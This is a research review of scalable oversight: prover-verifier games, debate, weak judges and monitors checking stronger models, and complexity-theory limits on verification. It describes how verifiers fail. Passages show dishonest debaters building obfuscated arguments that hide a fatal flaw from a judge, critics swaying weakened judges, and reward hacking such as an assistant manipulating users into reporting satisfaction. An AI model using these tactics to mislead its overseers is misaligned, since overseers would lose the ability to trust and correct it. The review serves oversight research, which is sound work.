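A verifier needs the justification only if it can't tell from the problem and the proposed answer alone whether the answer is right. This is slightly stricter than being unable to solve the problem. A verifier that can't solve x³ + x = 130 can still substitute 5 and find that 125 + 5 = 130, so the prover could leave out its working and still convince it. For yes-or-no questions, checking an answer is the same as solving the problem, since rejecting "yes" amounts to answering "no".

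The verifier must also be strong enough to check justifications. The proof of Theorem 1 relies on some verifier having a loss of 0. If we exclude every verifier that can judge answers without a justification, a weaker one that is complete and sound must still exist, as Anil and colleagues assume. In the factoring example, this verifier can multiply but has no time to search for factors.

Hammond and Adam-Day limit the verifier in their definition of the game, which requires its lowest possible loss to be far higher when the provers send random messages than when they send real ones. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which models a judge advised by two AI consultants, similarly assumes that the judge is less capable than at least one of them.

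### Gaps in information, data and capability

A verifier may be unable to judge an answer without a justification because it is missing information, has too few examples to learn from, or can't do the reasoning. Researchers have studied all three cases, and results for one don't automatically apply to the others.

In an information gap, the prover has seen something the verifier hasn't. Both of Anil and colleagues' experiments have this gap, as do many experiments on debate, in which two AI models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. The judge typically answers questions about a story it hasn't read, using passages the debaters quote. The judge doesn't have to be weaker than the debaters. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) describes a version in which GPT-4-Turbo plays every role and only the judge lacks the text.

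In a data gap, the verifier has fewer examples than it would need to learn the answer itself. In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020) studied a prover that claims to have found a good rule for predicting labels, such as whether an email is spam. The verifier must use its own labeled examples to accept good rules and reject bad ones. According to Kirchner and colleagues' summary of this line of work, the number of examples it needs can grow with the square root of the VC dimension, a measure of how varied the candidate rules are. The number needed to learn a rule without help grows with the dimension itself. For a dimension of 10,000, ignoring constants, checking takes 100 examples and learning takes 10,000. However, Goldwasser and colleagues also found a class of rules for which checking takes about as many examples as learning.

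*On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) points out that the verifier can have a worse kind of data than the prover, as well as less of it. For example, the prover may be able to ask for the label of any case, while the verifier gets labels only for random cases.

Kirchner and colleagues assume a capability gap, in which the verifier sees everything the prover sees but can't do the reasoning. Hammond and Adam-Day built a small example in which the verifier must judge whether two networks of points and lines are the same apart from how they are drawn. The verifier sees both networks but, depending on its size, may be unable to compare them. It can pick a point in one network and ask the prover for the matching point in the other. The prover helped most when the verifier could not do the task alone but could learn to do it by asking. Anil and colleagues' version of the game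 gave no improvement because it doesn't let the verifier ask questions.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate between language models on nine tasks. When the judge could not see the source article, it answered more accurately after reading a debate than without one. It did better still when given the article and no debate. On tasks where the judge saw everything and was merely weaker than the debaters, debate had little or no advantage over answering directly.

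Checking may be unusually easy when the article is hidden from the judge. Kenton and colleagues gave the judge a tool that confirmed whether each quotation appeared in the article, and a genuine quotation can settle a question without difficult reasoning. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that the advantage of debate shrinks when the judge can read the passage, which suggests that some of the gain came from finding evidence rather than from better checking. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports good results with a hidden text but cautions that they may not extend to differences in reasoning skill.

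Elasky and colleagues tested the effect of a capability gap directly, with programming and logic problems that the judge could see in full. Adding a critic, a second model that agreed or disagreed with the proposed answer, improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairs of models. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tended to treat the critic's objections as testimony instead of checking them.

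A capability gap can close when the verifier gets more time to reason, while an information gap lasts as long as the text stays hidden. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) instead weakened the judge, on the expectation that it would rely more on the debate. Adding a turn in which the model defending its answer replied to its critic helped the weakened judge more than the standard one. With that reply, training with the weakened judge reached nearly the same accuracy as training with the standard judge and no reply. But the critic could also easily sway the weakened judge.

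## Whether model verifiers read the reasoning or solve the problem again

A verifier that reads the reasoning and one that solves the problem again give the same verdict on most solutions, because sound reasoning usually ends in a right answer and flawed reasoning in a wrong one. Which one a verifier is doing therefore can't be inferred from high accuracy. The difference shows when a solution reaches the right answer through a mistake, or when the verifier judges problems it can't solve. Experiments since 2022 cover both situations, and the results seem to depend heavily on whether the verifier can write out its own working.

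### Verifiers that judge without working

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained two kinds of reward model at DeepMind on the school math problems from Cobbe and colleagues' experiment. Both estimate, after each step of a solution, the probability that it is correct. The outcome-supervised model learned from final answers. All the steps of a solution were labeled correct if it ended in the right number, and incorrect otherwise. The process-supervised model learned from people who marked the first major mistake in each solution. Steps before the mistake counted as correct and the rest as incorrect.

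The outcome-supervised model was trained on final-answer labels, but its verdicts agreed with those labels only 77% of the time, compared with 85% for human step labels. Uesato and colleagues suspect that learning to recognise a correct step is simpler than learning to compute the final answer internally and compare it with the one given.

Part of the difference arises because the verifier judges early steps before seeing the rest of the solution. When a solution starts well and goes wrong later, its early steps carry the final-answer label "incorrect", but a verifier that has read only those steps has no information about the later mistake. It will agree with the human labels because they also concern only the steps so far. This explanation doesn't apply at the last step, where the verifier has the whole solution. There the two sets of labels differ only for solutions that reach the right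 answer through a mistake, and the verifier still agreed more with the human labels. It must therefore have rejected more than half of those solutions, even though its training treated them all as correct. A verifier that only compared answers would have accepted them. The evidence is thin, however, because the comparison used 162 solutions and only some of them reached the right answer through flawed reasoning.

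A larger comparison supports the same conclusion. A prover trained on human-written solutions wrote 96 solutions to each problem. Uesato and colleagues first picked one at random from those with the most common answer. Among the selected solutions with a right answer, 11.4% contained a mistake in the reasoning. When the outcome-supervised model selected the solutions instead, the figure fell to 4.4%. A verifier that looked only at answers would have had no basis for choosing between two solutions with the same answer.

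The reward model also affected what a prover learned. Uesato and colleagues took a model that had seen only five worked examples and trained one version to imitate all of its own solutions that reached the right answer, and another to imitate whichever of its solutions the reward model scored highest. In both cases, a reward model also selected the final output. Among solutions with the right answer, 12.4% of the first version's had flawed reasoning, compared with 5.5% of the second's.

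One of the flawed solutions is for a problem about how many face masks a man uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The solution correctly finds that he uses 6 masks a day, then states that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplies by 2 to get the correct answer, 12. Training on final answers reinforces the false statement along with the rest of the solution.

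Uesato and colleagues call 12.4% the best error rate from training directly on final answers, but they also report 3.7% for a prover that learned from human-written solutions before training on final answers. The reward model's advantage therefore applies to provers that start without such solutions. The figures are also noisy, because the two people who rated each solution often disagreed. Counting only mistakes that both raters found gives 2.1% for the prover with the 12.4% rate and 2.6% for the one trained on the reward model's scores. Counting mistakes that either rater found gives 22.8% and 8.4%.

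This verifier had 70 billion parameters, as many as the prover, but it had to give its verdict immediately after each step, without writing out any working of its own. Like Cobbe and colleagues' GPT-3, a large model may fail at a problem when it can't write out a solution first. The capability gap that premise 1 requires can therefore come from the computation available at judging time, even between models of equal size.

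Uesato and colleagues warn against generalising from mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer, so labelling final answers is nearly the same as labelling the reasoning. In other fields, bad conduct can improve the measured outcome. For example, an assistant might manipulate its users into reporting that they are satisfied, and a verifier trained on those outcomes could learn to approve the manipulation.

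Later work is more favourable to training on answers alone. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that such training already encourages correct reasoning. It measured this with a language model judge instructed to identify errors "even if the final answer is correct". The measurement depends on the judge checking the steps, but models with room to write often solve the problem again instead.

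### Verifiers with room to solve the problem

*Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) tested how well models trained to reason at length could check the individual steps of a solution. Some solved the problem from scratch instead, which the paper attributes to their training. Others kept trying new ways to verify the solution until they ran out of tokens. For one model with 14 billion parameters, accurate checks typically took fewer than 3,000 tokens, while many inaccurate ones took between 7,000 and 8,000.

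Developers sometimes instruct the verifier not to solve the problem again. *AgentV-RL* (2026), for example, uses a prompt that instructs the verifier to inspect the solution step by step and not to "produce a fresh full solution". Such an instruction makes the verifier more likely to read the reasoning but can't guarantee that it will.

Zhou and colleagues studied the behaviour in 15 models. Each model wrote 64 solutions to each of 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. The researchers measured a problem's difficulty by the models' average success rate on it. Each model then judged up to eight solutions per problem from every model, half of them correct where possible. The verifiers wrote out their reasoning before each verdict and never saw the ground-truth label.

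On harder problems, the verifiers accepted fewer of the correct solutions, but their rate of rejecting wrong ones showed no consistent trend. This is roughly what would happen if they solved each problem again and compared answers. A verifier that gets the wrong answer rejects correct solutions, but it also rejects most wrong ones, because two wrong answers rarely match unless the problem is multiple choice.

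Zhou and colleagues looked for direct signs of this by having another model search the verifiers' reasoning for mistakes in solving the problem. On hard problems, the model found such mistakes for 39.1% of the wrongly rejected solutions. For the other 61%, it may have missed some mistakes, or the verifiers may have tried to follow the prover's steps and misjudged them.

The effect of the prover's strength suggests that the verifiers read the reasoning. Qwen2.5-72B accepted far more wrong solutions from a strong prover than from a weak one, on problems that every prover sometimes got wrong, so easier problems can't explain the difference. A verifier that only compared answers would not favor a coherent wrong solution over one that contradicts itself. The strong provers' wrong solutions might instead pass because those provers make the same mistakes as the verifier and reach the same wrong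 answers. But if the solutions pass because they are more coherent, as Zhou and colleagues suggest, the verifier must be following the text and missing the mistake. A verifier may well do both, solving the problem and then reading the solution with an answer already in mind.

Zhou and colleagues also compared each verifier's accuracy at judging with its ability to solve problems. They measured judging accuracy as the average of two rates, the share of correct solutions accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected, so chance is 0.5. The relationship differed with difficulty:

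| Problems | Average success rate of the 15 models | Judging accuracy as the verifier's solving ability rises |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10–30% | Levels off at about 0.65 in mathematics and stays flat in the other subjects |
| Medium | 40–50% | Rises steadily, with a correlation above 0.9 |
| Easy | 80–90% | Rises steadily up to a solving ability of about 0.9, then much faster |

The close relationship between solving and verifying ability on medium problems is consistent with verifiers solving the problem again, but better solvers are probably also better at reading the reasoning. On hard problems, where premise 1 is most likely to hold, greater solving ability helped verifiers little, and they did worse than chance on hard reasoning problems in ordinary language.

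### Judges that get the answer wrong themselves

Strong verifiers differ from weak ones in more than solving ability, so comparing the two doesn't isolate its effect. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) instead compared each judge's performance on questions it could answer with its performance on questions it couldn't. Finance professionals wrote 160 of the questions, and another 40 on mathematics and reasoning came from an existing test. Six models answered all 200, human experts graded the 1,200 answers, and five of the models then acted as judges. In one task, the judge saw one correct and one incorrect answer and had to pick the correct one.

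The table shows how closely three judges agreed with the experts on this task, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The judges worked with no reference answer, with their own answer as the reference, or with an expert's answer as the reference.

| Judge | Could it answer the question? | No reference | Own answer | Expert's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
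| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | Yes | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 | No | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |

If the judges could check an explanation without knowing the answer, their agreement with the experts should have fallen much less on questions they couldn't answer. Those questions were presumably also harder to check, but difficulty can't fully explain the drop, because giving the judges an expert's answer restored most of the agreement. That answer also included full reasoning, so it gave them a method as well as a result. The judges did keep some ability to check, since GPT-4o and Llama, without a reference, still agreed with the experts more than expected by chance on questions they had got wrong. GPT-4o also did better with no reference than with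 its own wrong answer, which may mean that it normally does more than compare answers, but the margins of error overlap.

Krumdick and colleagues then edited the experts' references to contain a mistake and end in a wrong result. They kept the references' style and did not change the answers being judged. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five judges' overall agreement with the experts was 0.69 with correct references, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with wrong references. The verdicts mostly followed the reference, whatever reasoning the answer contained, partly because a judge that receives a reference is supposed to grade against it. In some cases the judge identified the reference as wrong and did not follow it.

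If verifiers tend to solve problems again, they should be worst at catching mistakes they would make themselves. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* tested 37 models on nine tasks and found this pattern. Its main measure, verifier gain, is the improvement from having a prover try again until the verifier accepts:

verifier gain = share of accepted solutions that are correct − share of all solutions that are correct

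For example, suppose half of a prover's solutions are correct, and the verifier accepts 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Then 45% of all solutions are correct and accepted, and 15% are wrong and accepted. So 75% of the accepted solutions are correct, compared with 50% of all solutions, a gain of 25 percentage points.

Gains were smallest when a model checked its own solutions and largest when the prover came from a different family of models. The more a prover's solutions resembled the verifier's own, the more wrong ones the verifier accepted. This would happen if the verifier solved the problem again and repeated the prover's mistake, but also if it read the solution and shared the prover's blind spots. Either way, a copy of the prover makes a poor verifier, even though it should follow the prover's reasoning at least as easily as any other model.

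The gains were also larger for mathematics and logic puzzles than for factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it.

A verifier may also neither solve the problem nor follow the reasoning. *From Calculation to Adjudication* found that judges of mathematical solutions tend to favour answers from stronger models, even when those answers are wrong. Simple features of the text, such as parts of speech, predicted 70–75% of the judges' behaviour. The judges may have used shortcuts based on style, like the one OpenAI's verifier could have learned from its two provers. The finding doesn't prove that they did, because correct and incorrect solutions may also differ in grammar.

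### Small models that check what they can't solve

The best evidence that model verifiers read the reasoning comes from Roytburg and colleagues, who asked three small models, called monitors, whether a piece of reasoning was fully correct. The monitors had to reply in one word, so they could not write out their own working. Each solved only about a fifth of the competition problems in the MATH dataset unaided.

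Roytburg and colleagues used two kinds of incorrect reasoning. For one, a larger model inserted a mistake into correct reasoning and carried it through to a wrong answer. The other consisted of natural failures on problems that most of the strong models got wrong. The table gives the monitors' accuracy on MATH, again averaged over correct and incorrect reasoning so that chance is 0.5:

| Monitor | Problems solved alone | Accuracy with inserted errors | Accuracy with natural errors |
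|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 21% | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 21% | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21% | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Solving the problem again can't plausibly explain Phi-3-Mini's results. A verifier that solved 21% of the problems and guessed on the rest would have an accuracy of 0.21 + 0.79 × 0.5, or about 0.61. To reach 0.87 this way, it would have to solve about 73% of them. Llama-3.2-1B solves as many problems as Phi-3-Mini but does no better than chance as a monitor, so models that are equally good at solving problems can differ greatly in how well they check solutions.

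Phi-3-Mini must have used something in the text, though perhaps not the logic. The larger model's edits may have left traces that a monitor could detect. Natural errors have no such traces, but they come from harder problems, so a monitor could do well by rejecting reasoning about any problem that looks difficult. Phi-3-Mini did well on both kinds of error, which is reassuring because neither shortcut alone would easily explain both results.

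Roytburg and colleagues also asked whether some provers' reasoning is easier for monitors to check. For this they used their transfer utility scores, which measure how much each prover's partial reasoning helps small models finish a problem. The problems came from competition mathematics, graduate-level science and the logic section of a law school entrance test.

The scores use only reasoning that led to a correct answer, with a cut after every third sentence. Let μ(x) be the share of the small models' continuations that reach the right answer from the first x% of the reasoning. Then:

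transfer utility = average of μ(x) over x = 2, 4, 6, …, 100

If a small model succeeds 20% of the time throughout the first half of the reasoning and 80% throughout the second half, the transfer utility is the average, 0.5. On MATH, Kimi-K2-Thinking scored 0.60 and GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.35. A prover could raise its score by stating the answer early for the small model to copy, so Roytburg and colleagues recomputed the scores, excluding partial reasoning that already contained the answer. The ranking of the models stayed similar.

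They then compared transfer utility with the precision of the monitors, the share of reasoning flagged as incorrect that really was incorrect. Low precision means many false alarms. These are the rank correlations for Phi-3-Mini across 11 provers, where 1 means that the two rankings are identical and 0 that they are unrelated:

| Subject | Errors | Correlation | After controlling for length |
|---|---|---|---|
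| Competition mathematics | Inserted | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Competition mathematics | Natural | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Law school logic | Inserted | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Law school logic | Natural | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Graduate science | Inserted | 0.77 | −0.09 |
| Graduate science | Natural | −0.31 | −0.15 |

Models that write more tend to score higher on transfer utility, so the analysis needs to control for length. In mathematics with inserted errors, the relationship remains after this control, but with only 11 provers, a correlation of 0.48 could easily be chance. In logic with inserted errors, the monitor raised fewer false alarms on provers with high transfer utility but didn't catch more of their errors. In science, no relationship remains after controlling for length, and the monitors were close to guessing there anyway.

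Across models and subjects, transfer utility also had a weak negative correlation with accuracy (−0.39, or −0.37 after controlling for length), so better solvers tended to write reasoning that was less useful to a weaker model. Existing reward models would not correct this, because their scores for correct solutions barely correlated with transfer utility (between −0.09 and 0.02).

As Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge, these correlations don't show that making one prover's reasoning more useful to small models would make it easier to check. The provers differ in many other ways, and a habit such as writing out every line of arithmetic could raise both transfer utility and the monitor's precision. Phi-3-Mini was also one of the two models that produced the transfer scores, so the correlation may partly reflect a style that suits that model. This is less likely to explain the result because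 a second monitor not used for the main scores, OLMo-3-7B, had correlations of about 0.7 in mathematics. To establish cause, researchers would have to train a single prover for higher transfer utility and see whether the monitors improved.

### Swapping answers and reasoning

Inserting an error that changes the final answer, as Roytburg and colleagues did, leaves open whether the monitor noticed the bad step or the wrong result. A sharper test would change one and keep the other. Starting from a correct solution, researchers would make one copy with an error in the reasoning but the same final answer, and another with the same reasoning but a different final answer. Each way of judging produces its own pattern of verdicts:

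| Solution | Follows the reasoning | Compares with its own right answer | Compares with its own wrong answer | Judges by style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Accept | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| Error in the reasoning, same answer | Reject | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| Same reasoning, different answer | Reject | Reject | Reject | Accept |

The solution about face masks is a naturally occurring example of the second row. Uesato and colleagues' comparison at the last step relies on such solutions, but they arose by chance, so they may differ from sound solutions in other ways. In a related intervention, Krumdick and colleagues edited the references that solutions are compared against and left the solutions unchanged.

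The edits are hard to disguise. A solution that contains an error and still ends in the right answer must also contain a second error that cancels the first or a step that doesn't follow. Either could look odd enough to reveal the edit. A fair test would also include harmless edits of the same size in the same places, and the verifier's score should fall only for the harmful ones. The test should include problems the verifier can't solve, because the argument depends on them.

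Whether a verifier should accept a solution also depends on its instructions. Zhou and colleagues count a solution as correct if its final answer is right, so their verifier should accept the second row. Roytburg and colleagues ask whether the reasoning is fully correct, so their monitors should reject it. When a verifier supplies a reward, the important measurement is how far its score drops when only the reasoning gets worse, because that drop is the prover's incentive to reason well. The measurement would need to be repeated during training, since a verifier that follows the reasoning in ordinary solutions may stop doing so once the prover's solutions change.

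## When checking is easier than solving

Premise 2, that checking a justification takes less work than solving the problem, holds for factoring. But nobody has proved how common such problems are, and some claims have no justification that a weaker verifier could check.

### Certificates and the class NP

A certificate is a text that lets a verifier quickly confirm that the answer to a question is "yes". For example, the factorization 83 × 97 is a certificate that 8051 is composite. Complexity theorists call a computation quick, or polynomial-time, if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions with a polynomial-time check that some certificate passes if the answer is "yes" and no certificate passes if the answer is "no". The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that a program can answer in polynomial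 time without a certificate.

Everything in P is also in NP, because a verifier that can solve the problem can ignore the certificate. The P versus NP problem is whether the two classes are the same. Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, explains it as whether every problem whose solution is easy to check is also easy to solve. Most researchers believe the classes differ, but the question has been open since 1971. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI proved an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP, by showing that computing the permanent, a number defined much like a matrix's determinant, takes more than polynomially many additions and multiplications. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that researchers had long considered this a "warmup" to P ≠ NP, which remains a conjecture.

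Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not establish premise 2 for a particular prover and verifier. It would show that some problems in NP have no polynomial-time solution, but not that factoring is one of them, and it would imply little about problems of the size a model is given. A proof that P = NP wouldn't refute the premise either, since solving a problem might still take n¹⁰⁰ steps when checking the answer takes n².

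A difference between finding and checking is easier to prove when we measure effort by something other than computing time. Suppose one card in a face-down deck of a thousand is red. Someone looking for it may have to turn over nearly every card, but someone told where it is can check by turning over just one. Goldwasser and colleagues' result also counts something other than computing steps, namely labeled examples.

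### Questioning the prover

*A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) compares a certificate to a proof in a book, which a reader can check but can't question. An interactive proof lets the verifier ask randomly chosen questions.

Suppose a prover claims that two networks of points and lines are different, and not just two drawings of the same network. A list matching the points of one to the points of the other would be a certificate that they are the same, but there is no obvious certificate that they are different. The verifier can still test the claim. It secretly picks one of the networks at random, scrambles the order of its points and asks the prover which network it picked. A powerful enough prover can always tell if the networks differ, but if they are the same, the scrambled copy could have come from either, so any prover can only guess. If the verifier repeats the test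 twenty times, the chance of guessing correctly every time is less than one in a million.

With enough rounds, this method lets a polynomial-time verifier check the answer to any question that a computer could settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computer took. *Proof-of-work certificates that can be efficiently computed in the cloud* (2018) gives the theorem in its usual form, IP = PSPACE. PSPACE contains all of NP, along with questions such as whether the first player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex. A written justification for a forced win might have to cover every possible reply by the opponent.

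Nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger than P. If the two were equal, the verifier could answer all these questions itself, so the theorem doesn't prove that the verifier gains anything from the prover. The honest prover may also need far more computing power than any real model has. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) reviews protocols in which the honest prover also runs in polynomial time, but these cover a narrower range of problems.

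### A model that proves its answers

Amit and colleagues trained a small language model to prove its answers to a fixed verification algorithm. The task was to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000, meaning the largest whole number that divides both. For 212 and 159, the answer is 53. The model sends this answer along with two whole numbers, here 1 and −1, which tell the verifier how to combine 212 and 159 to get 53. The verifier then checks two things:

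- 53 divides both numbers: 212 = 4 × 53 and 159 = 3 × 53.
- The combination gives 53: 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53.

The proof needs both parts. Divisibility shows that 53 is a common divisor but not that it is the greatest, since 1 also divides both numbers. The subtraction rules out anything larger, because any number that divides 212 and 159 must also divide their difference, 53. But the subtraction alone doesn't show that 53 is a common divisor, because subtracting multiples of the two numbers doesn't always give one. For example, 2 × 212 − 2 × 159 = 106, and 106 does not divide 159.

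This verifier is sound against every prover, meaning that none can get it to accept a wrong answer. If a prover answers 51, the verifier rejects it because 51 doesn't divide 212. An answer of 1 passes the divisibility test, but no combination of the two numbers gives 1, because every combination is a multiple of 53.

The check doesn't always save work. Euclid's algorithm, the standard way to find the answer, divides the larger number by the smaller, then keeps dividing the last divisor by the last remainder until the remainder is zero. For 212 and 159 this takes two divisions, which is less work than the check's two multiplications, one addition and two divisions. For 6765 and 4181 it takes 18 divisions, while the check takes the same five operations. Amit and colleagues point out that finding the proof is a polynomial-time problem, so checking can take less work than solving even when both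 are easy.

They tested each version of the model on 1,000 new pairs of numbers:

| Training | Correct answers | Answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | not applicable |
| Accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Accepted proofs, then reward from the verifier | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Accepted proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The model trained on accepted proofs nearly always found the right answer but often failed to prove it, so justifying an answer was a separate skill it had to learn. Reinforcement learning on the verifier's verdicts improved this skill slowly. The run started with a model that could prove fewer than half its answers and took more than a month on one graphics processor.

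Adding the first few steps of Euclid's algorithm to the training examples worked better and took about 75 minutes. The model wrote these steps before its proof, and a program removed them before passing the proof to the verifier. The steps therefore helped the model find a proof but weren't needed to check it. The legibility tax was only about one percentage point.

These results depend on a verifier that people designed for one task and proved sound. Hammond and Adam-Day contrast such hand-crafted verifiers with learned ones like their own. Amit and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires a separate model for each task. Someone would have to find a way to check claims in ordinary prose before applying the method to them.

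### Claims with no short check

A verifier can't confirm a recalled fact, such as the melting point of a metal, by reasoning alone. Spelling out more steps doesn't help if the verifier has never learned the fact, which is how Roytburg and colleagues explained their null result for graduate-level science. If the verifier can look the fact up, a reference to the right page may be enough justification.

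Recognition is harder to justify because there may be nothing to look up. Kirchner and colleagues give the example of recognising a face, and there are similar cases in expert work. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano distinguish between knowledge gained by step-by-step reasoning and knowledge gained by generalising from many examples. They think experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer even when they could not, in a reasonable time, write an argument for it that a layperson could check. A language model learns largely by generalising from data, so much of what it knows may be of this kind.

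Claims that nothing was missed are also difficult to check, as Yin (2026) points out in *Grading the Graders*. Suppose a prover says the only solution of x² = 5x is 5. A verifier can substitute 5 and find that both sides equal 25, but this won't reveal that the prover left out 0. Yin calls this the "completeness blind spot", where "completeness" means that the list of answers is complete, not that the verifier accepts correct answers. The same difficulty affects claims that a program has no security flaws or that no study contradicts a finding.

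Some of these claims have a short check. Calling a number the "greatest common divisor" means claiming that no larger common divisor was missed, and one subtraction proves it. A quadratic equation has at most two solutions, so a prover that gives both 0 and 5 has shown that its list is complete. The claim that no matching exists for the networks has no obvious certificate, but the verifier can test it by asking questions. Yin argues that such guarantees are possible only for properties that someone can specify formally. For open-ended claims about the world, a verifier can confirm what the prover reports but can't establish that nothing is missing.

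### Flaws that nobody can locate

A verifier may not have time to check every step of a long argument, even if each step is easy to check. Debate is a possible solution. One debater breaks a claim into smaller claims, its opponent picks one to dispute, and they repeat this until they reach a claim simple enough for the judge to decide. The judge then has to examine only one path through the argument. In theory, if the debaters have unlimited computing power, this allows a polynomial-time judge to reach correct verdicts on any question in PSPACE.

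In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people about physics problems. They wanted attentive judges who knew less physics than the debaters, so each judge had to answer five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. They also changed the rules to prevent several dishonest tactics, such as making an ambiguous statement and deciding later what it meant.

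They had no fix for one remaining tactic. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that contained a fatal error but gave no indication of where it was. They called this an obfuscated argument, and as far as they could tell, a debater could build one for every physics question they had been studying.

Their method for building one is easiest to see in formal logic. To defend a false answer F, the dishonest debater picks a statement A that has about a 50% chance of being true, and makes two claims:

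- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is true, the "if" claim is false, because F is false. If A is false, the false claim is the one that says A is true, and the "if" claim counts as true in logic because its condition isn't met. Someone who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which claim to dispute. The debater then defends each claim the same way with new statements, producing four claims, then eight, and so on, with only one false each time. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and a judge who checks one at random has less than a 0.1% chance of finding the false one.

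The honest debater may know that F is false and still be unable to say which step is wrong. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A standard test quickly shows that it is composite without revealing its factors. The dishonest debater argues that it is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but if the honest debater could always tell which one as the dishonest debater kept dividing the range, the honest debater could factor the number.

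They doubted that this argument would succeed, because the honest debater could explain to the judge that factoring is far harder than testing whether a number is prime. In the physics debates, they found no such obvious difference between honest and dishonest arguments. Two of the honest arguments had reached about 30 claims each with less than half written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim to favour the honest side. An honest debater might sense from experience that the opponent's approach was suspicious, but that experience is hard to turn into steps a judge can check.

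The dishonest debater can also make the honest one's complaint, that there is an error somewhere, against a correct argument. If the judge dismisses complaints that don't identify the error, obfuscated arguments succeed and soundness fails. If the judge accepts them, long correct arguments lose and completeness fails.

Barnes and Christiano gave examples but did not measure how often the tactic wins or systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws. They concluded that a judge can trust a large argument only if it is small enough that a search would find a single flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws could make it wrong. A solution of a few lines avoids this problem because the verifier can read every step.

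### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) propose rules under which the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. A prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and an estimator assigns a probability to each. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it considers too high or too low, and says which. In the next round, the prover breaks that claim down further, and the estimator's new probabilities are checked against its earlier one. The prover gains if they differ in the direction it predicted and loses if they differ in the other direction. In the last round, human judgement replaces the new probabilities.

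Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten parts, exactly one of which is false, and neither model can identify the false one. The estimator can reject the whole claim while giving each part a 90% chance of being true, because each is equally likely to be the false one. Whichever part the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the error is at most 0.01. The prover gets almost no reward because it can't show that the estimator is wrong.

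An honest prover can rely on winning only if its argument meets two conditions:

- Provability: a prover of the kind in training can correctly answer every smaller claim in the argument.
- Stability: if each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being judged wrongly, the probability that the conclusion changes is at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective, where two-thirds of the studies do. Reversing the majority would take flaws in a quarter of the favourable studies, which gives ρ = 4. If a conclusion depends on every part of its support, ρ equals the number of parts, because an error in any one is enough to change the conclusion.

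For an argument with d levels below the original claim, they prove that an honest prover whose argument meets both conditions can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does. They also prove that for every prover there is an estimator that limits the prover's average reward to

(share of questions the prover answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η

where η can be as small as desired if the estimator has enough computing power. This limit needs neither condition, so it applies to obfuscated arguments too. A prover that often lies therefore earns less on average than one that answers correctly with stable arguments.

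The protocol has an advantage only when ρ is much smaller than the number of parts at each split, as it can be when a conclusion rests on many independent pieces of evidence. This condition is close to the robustness that Barnes and Christiano required. If an argument instead splits each claim into two parts that must both be true, ρ = 2. After ten levels the argument has 1,024 parts, and the honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/2,048, which is about as small as the chance of finding one false part by checking at random. When a true claim has only unstable arguments, the prover loses even if both models correctly classify the claim as true, so the protocol gives up some completeness to preserve soundness.

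A further theorem about training shows that if both conditions hold on nearly all questions, then in any equilibrium where the prover commits to its strategy first, the prover answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly. "Nearly all" is demanding, since each condition may fail on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions. For 95% accuracy with ρ = 4 and three levels, that is about 4 questions in 100,000.

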